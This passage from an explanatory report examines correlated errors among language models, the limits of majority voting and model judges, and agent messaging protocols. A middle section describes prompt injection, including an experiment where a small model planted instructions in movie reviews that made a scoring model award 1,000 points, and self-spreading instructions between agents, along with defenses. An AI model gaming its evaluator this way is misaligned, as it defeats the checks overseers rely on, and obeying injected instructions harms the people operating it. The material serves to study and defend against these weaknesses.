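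The loss in this example is only about half a percent. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 62 percent of the time, its accuracy would outweigh the lost independence and both firms should use it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in a more general model, with any number of firms and sources of advice, firms acting in their own interest still get at least half of the best possible total. They could still lose up to half, which is a lot, though Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos find the result reassuring. The guarantee also assumes that for any two candidates, the advice is more likely to rank them correctly than not. It weakens if the advice is biased against some candidates, which is a likely problem when every firm uses the same model.

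### How often different models make the same mistake

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the firms' recruiters make independent mistakes. If the firms replace them with different language models, the mistakes are less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

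Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each ranked applicants for the same job with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had picked applicants at random. However, 20 firms with perfect judgment would all have interviewed the same quarter and left the other 75 percent with none. Rejection by every firm is therefore a sign of shared error only if the applicant was qualified.

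*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests that the problem persists in newer models. It tested models as judges that decide which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. A company that buys its second judge from another leading developer may therefore gain little independence. The correlation between frontier models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate.

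Asking the same model again helps even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated answers from one model typically had a correlation of 1.00 on the paper's measure, so a vote among three such answers was hardly better than a single answer.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models don't share a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Similarly, models that have little else in common may choose the same plausible wrong answer on a test. Whatever the cause of a shared error, users who rely on a vote among the models will get the wrong answer.

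### What three votes are worth

Suppose three agents each err 10 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote reduces the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. If the agents always agree, it stays at 10 percent. If they all copy one answer 60 percent of the time and answer independently otherwise, it is

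0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.028 = 0.071

or about 7.1 percent. Most of the benefit of voting has gone.

Agents can also share weak spots without copying. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with a shared state that changes every agent's error rate at once. For example, suppose each agent errs on 4 percent of ordinary questions and 64 percent of tricky ones, and one question in ten is tricky. Each agent still errs 10 percent of the time overall. The majority is then wrong this often:

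| Number of agents | Independent | Copying 60% of the time | Shared weak spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| Very many | 0% | 6.0% | 10% |

When agents share weak spots, a vote among nine does worse than a vote among three. Most agents get tricky questions wrong, so adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that adding voters can't fix situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

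*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found this pattern in practice. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so voting often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

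Average correlations can also understate the chance that all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 frontier models in a pool were wrong on about 3 percent of questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from pairwise correlations. The finding rests on only 16 questions in one test and 6 in another, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

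Correlation also makes a unanimous vote less reliable. If the three agents with a 10 percent error rate are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in 730. If they copy 60 percent of the time, it is wrong about one time in 15. A company that sends only split votes to a human reviewer would reduce the error rate from 7.1 to 6.0 percent at best, because most errors are unanimous.

### Errors and instructions that spread

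Agents whose errors are independent at first can pick up one another's errors by exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues tested this with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article repeatedly in different styles, such as "strictly factual" or "for teenagers". After each rewrite, a new copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the latest version, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Accuracy declined gradually over successive rewrites.

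Small losses add up in such a chain. If each rewrite preserved 97 percent of the facts, about 74 percent would survive ten rewrites and 54 percent twenty, even though no single editor would seem careless. Checking each version against the original article would catch the losses, most of which a check against only the previous version would miss.

Messages can also carry instructions. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing an instruction in a document or message that the model is only supposed to read.

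Hammond and colleagues showed that one model can do this to another without being asked. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 texts that mentioned this weakness, then asked it to write movie reviews that would get the highest possible score from another model on a scale from 0 to 10. About 4 percent of the reviews contained an instruction that led the scoring model to award 1,000 points. The model never wrote such instructions when told that a person would do the scoring. Further training that rewarded high scores quickly made them more common. Llama 2 is an old model, but the experiment reveals a general weakness of using one model to check another, because the checker has to read text that the other model wrote.

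An instruction can spread further if it also makes each agent pass it on. In 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari demonstrated such instructions, which moved between agents much like a computer virus. Whether one spreads widely depends on a simple product:

new agents affected by each agent = agents it contacts × chance that each obeys

If each affected agent contacts five others and each of those obeys 30 percent of the time, it affects 1.5 more agents on average and the instruction spreads. If it contacts only three, it affects 0.9 on average and the instruction eventually dies out. Building agents on the same model raises the chance that they obey, because an instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the others. If every copy obeys, an agent that contacts five others affects all five.

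### What agent protocols check

Agents from different companies need common rules for exchanging messages. Two widely used protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 to let agents send each other tasks.

Both protocols rely mainly on ordinary web security. Encryption protects messages in transit, and credentials such as access tokens let the receiver check who is calling and what the caller may do. The 2025 versions of MCP made this authorization optional. In A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" describing its abilities, which its owner can sign so that others can detect a forgery.

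Like the signatures on vehicle messages, these checks keep out strangers but don't establish that a message is true or free of instructions from somebody else. An agent that has read a malicious web page can pass on the page's instructions through an encrypted connection with valid credentials. An agent card can describe abilities that the agent doesn't have. The receiving agent's developer has to deal with these problems separately.

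### Reducing shared errors without losing coordination

The most obvious remedy is to use different models, but choosing different brands isn't enough. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to predict which models fail together. They compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended questions. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the models share patterns in how they arrange text. After correcting for chance, they found that the least similar pairs by this measure shared about half as many errors on other tests as the most similar pairs. The link was modest but appeared on all ten tests. Differences in the meaning of two models' answers had almost no relationship to how many errors they shared.

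Agents coordinate somewhat less well when they are built on different models. In the naming task, replacing a copy with a different model reduced successful matches from 72 to 53 percent. Using different models is still worthwhile when agents check each other's work, because they don't need to match. It is harder to justify when they have to act together at once, unless they can exchange messages or follow a rule agreed on beforehand.

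When several agents run on one model, their votes should not be counted as separate opinions. If five of nine voters are copies of the same model, they decide every question on which they agree. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family of models one vote. This helps if every family is right more often than not, but it can give a weak model as much influence as several strong ones.

Another option is to give the agents different information. One agent could read a company's accounts while another reads its customers' complaints, so a misleading document would affect only one of them. But the agents may then recommend incompatible plans, and someone has to combine their information. Telling copies to play different people is a poor substitute. When Ballestero and colleagues gave models the ages, occupations and other traits of real participants, copies of one model still gave the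 same answer far more often than people did when different answers were rewarded. Across pairs of models generally, the personas made the models worse at matching answers and no better at giving different ones.

Checks that don't rely on another model's opinion can catch errors that all the agents share. Running a program, looking up the text of a law or comparing a summary with its source can show that a unanimous answer is wrong. A second language model is a less reliable check. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Independent checks take time, so a company that can check only some answers should include some unanimous ones.

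Limiting how agents forward messages is the most direct defense against instructions that spread from agent to agent. An operator can restrict how many agents each one may contact, require a person's approval before an agent forwards outside text, or label such text so that the next agent treats it only as information. Lee and Tiwari found that labeling messages from other agents greatly reduced the spread when combined with other defenses. But a limit that stops malicious instructions after two steps also keeps true warnings from going further.

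Agents can sometimes avoid this problem by exchanging only fixed kinds of data, as cars do when they broadcast their speed and position. A delivery agent that can send only an order number and an arrival time can hardly pass on a hidden instruction. But it can still send a false time, and it can't explain that a bridge on its route is closed.
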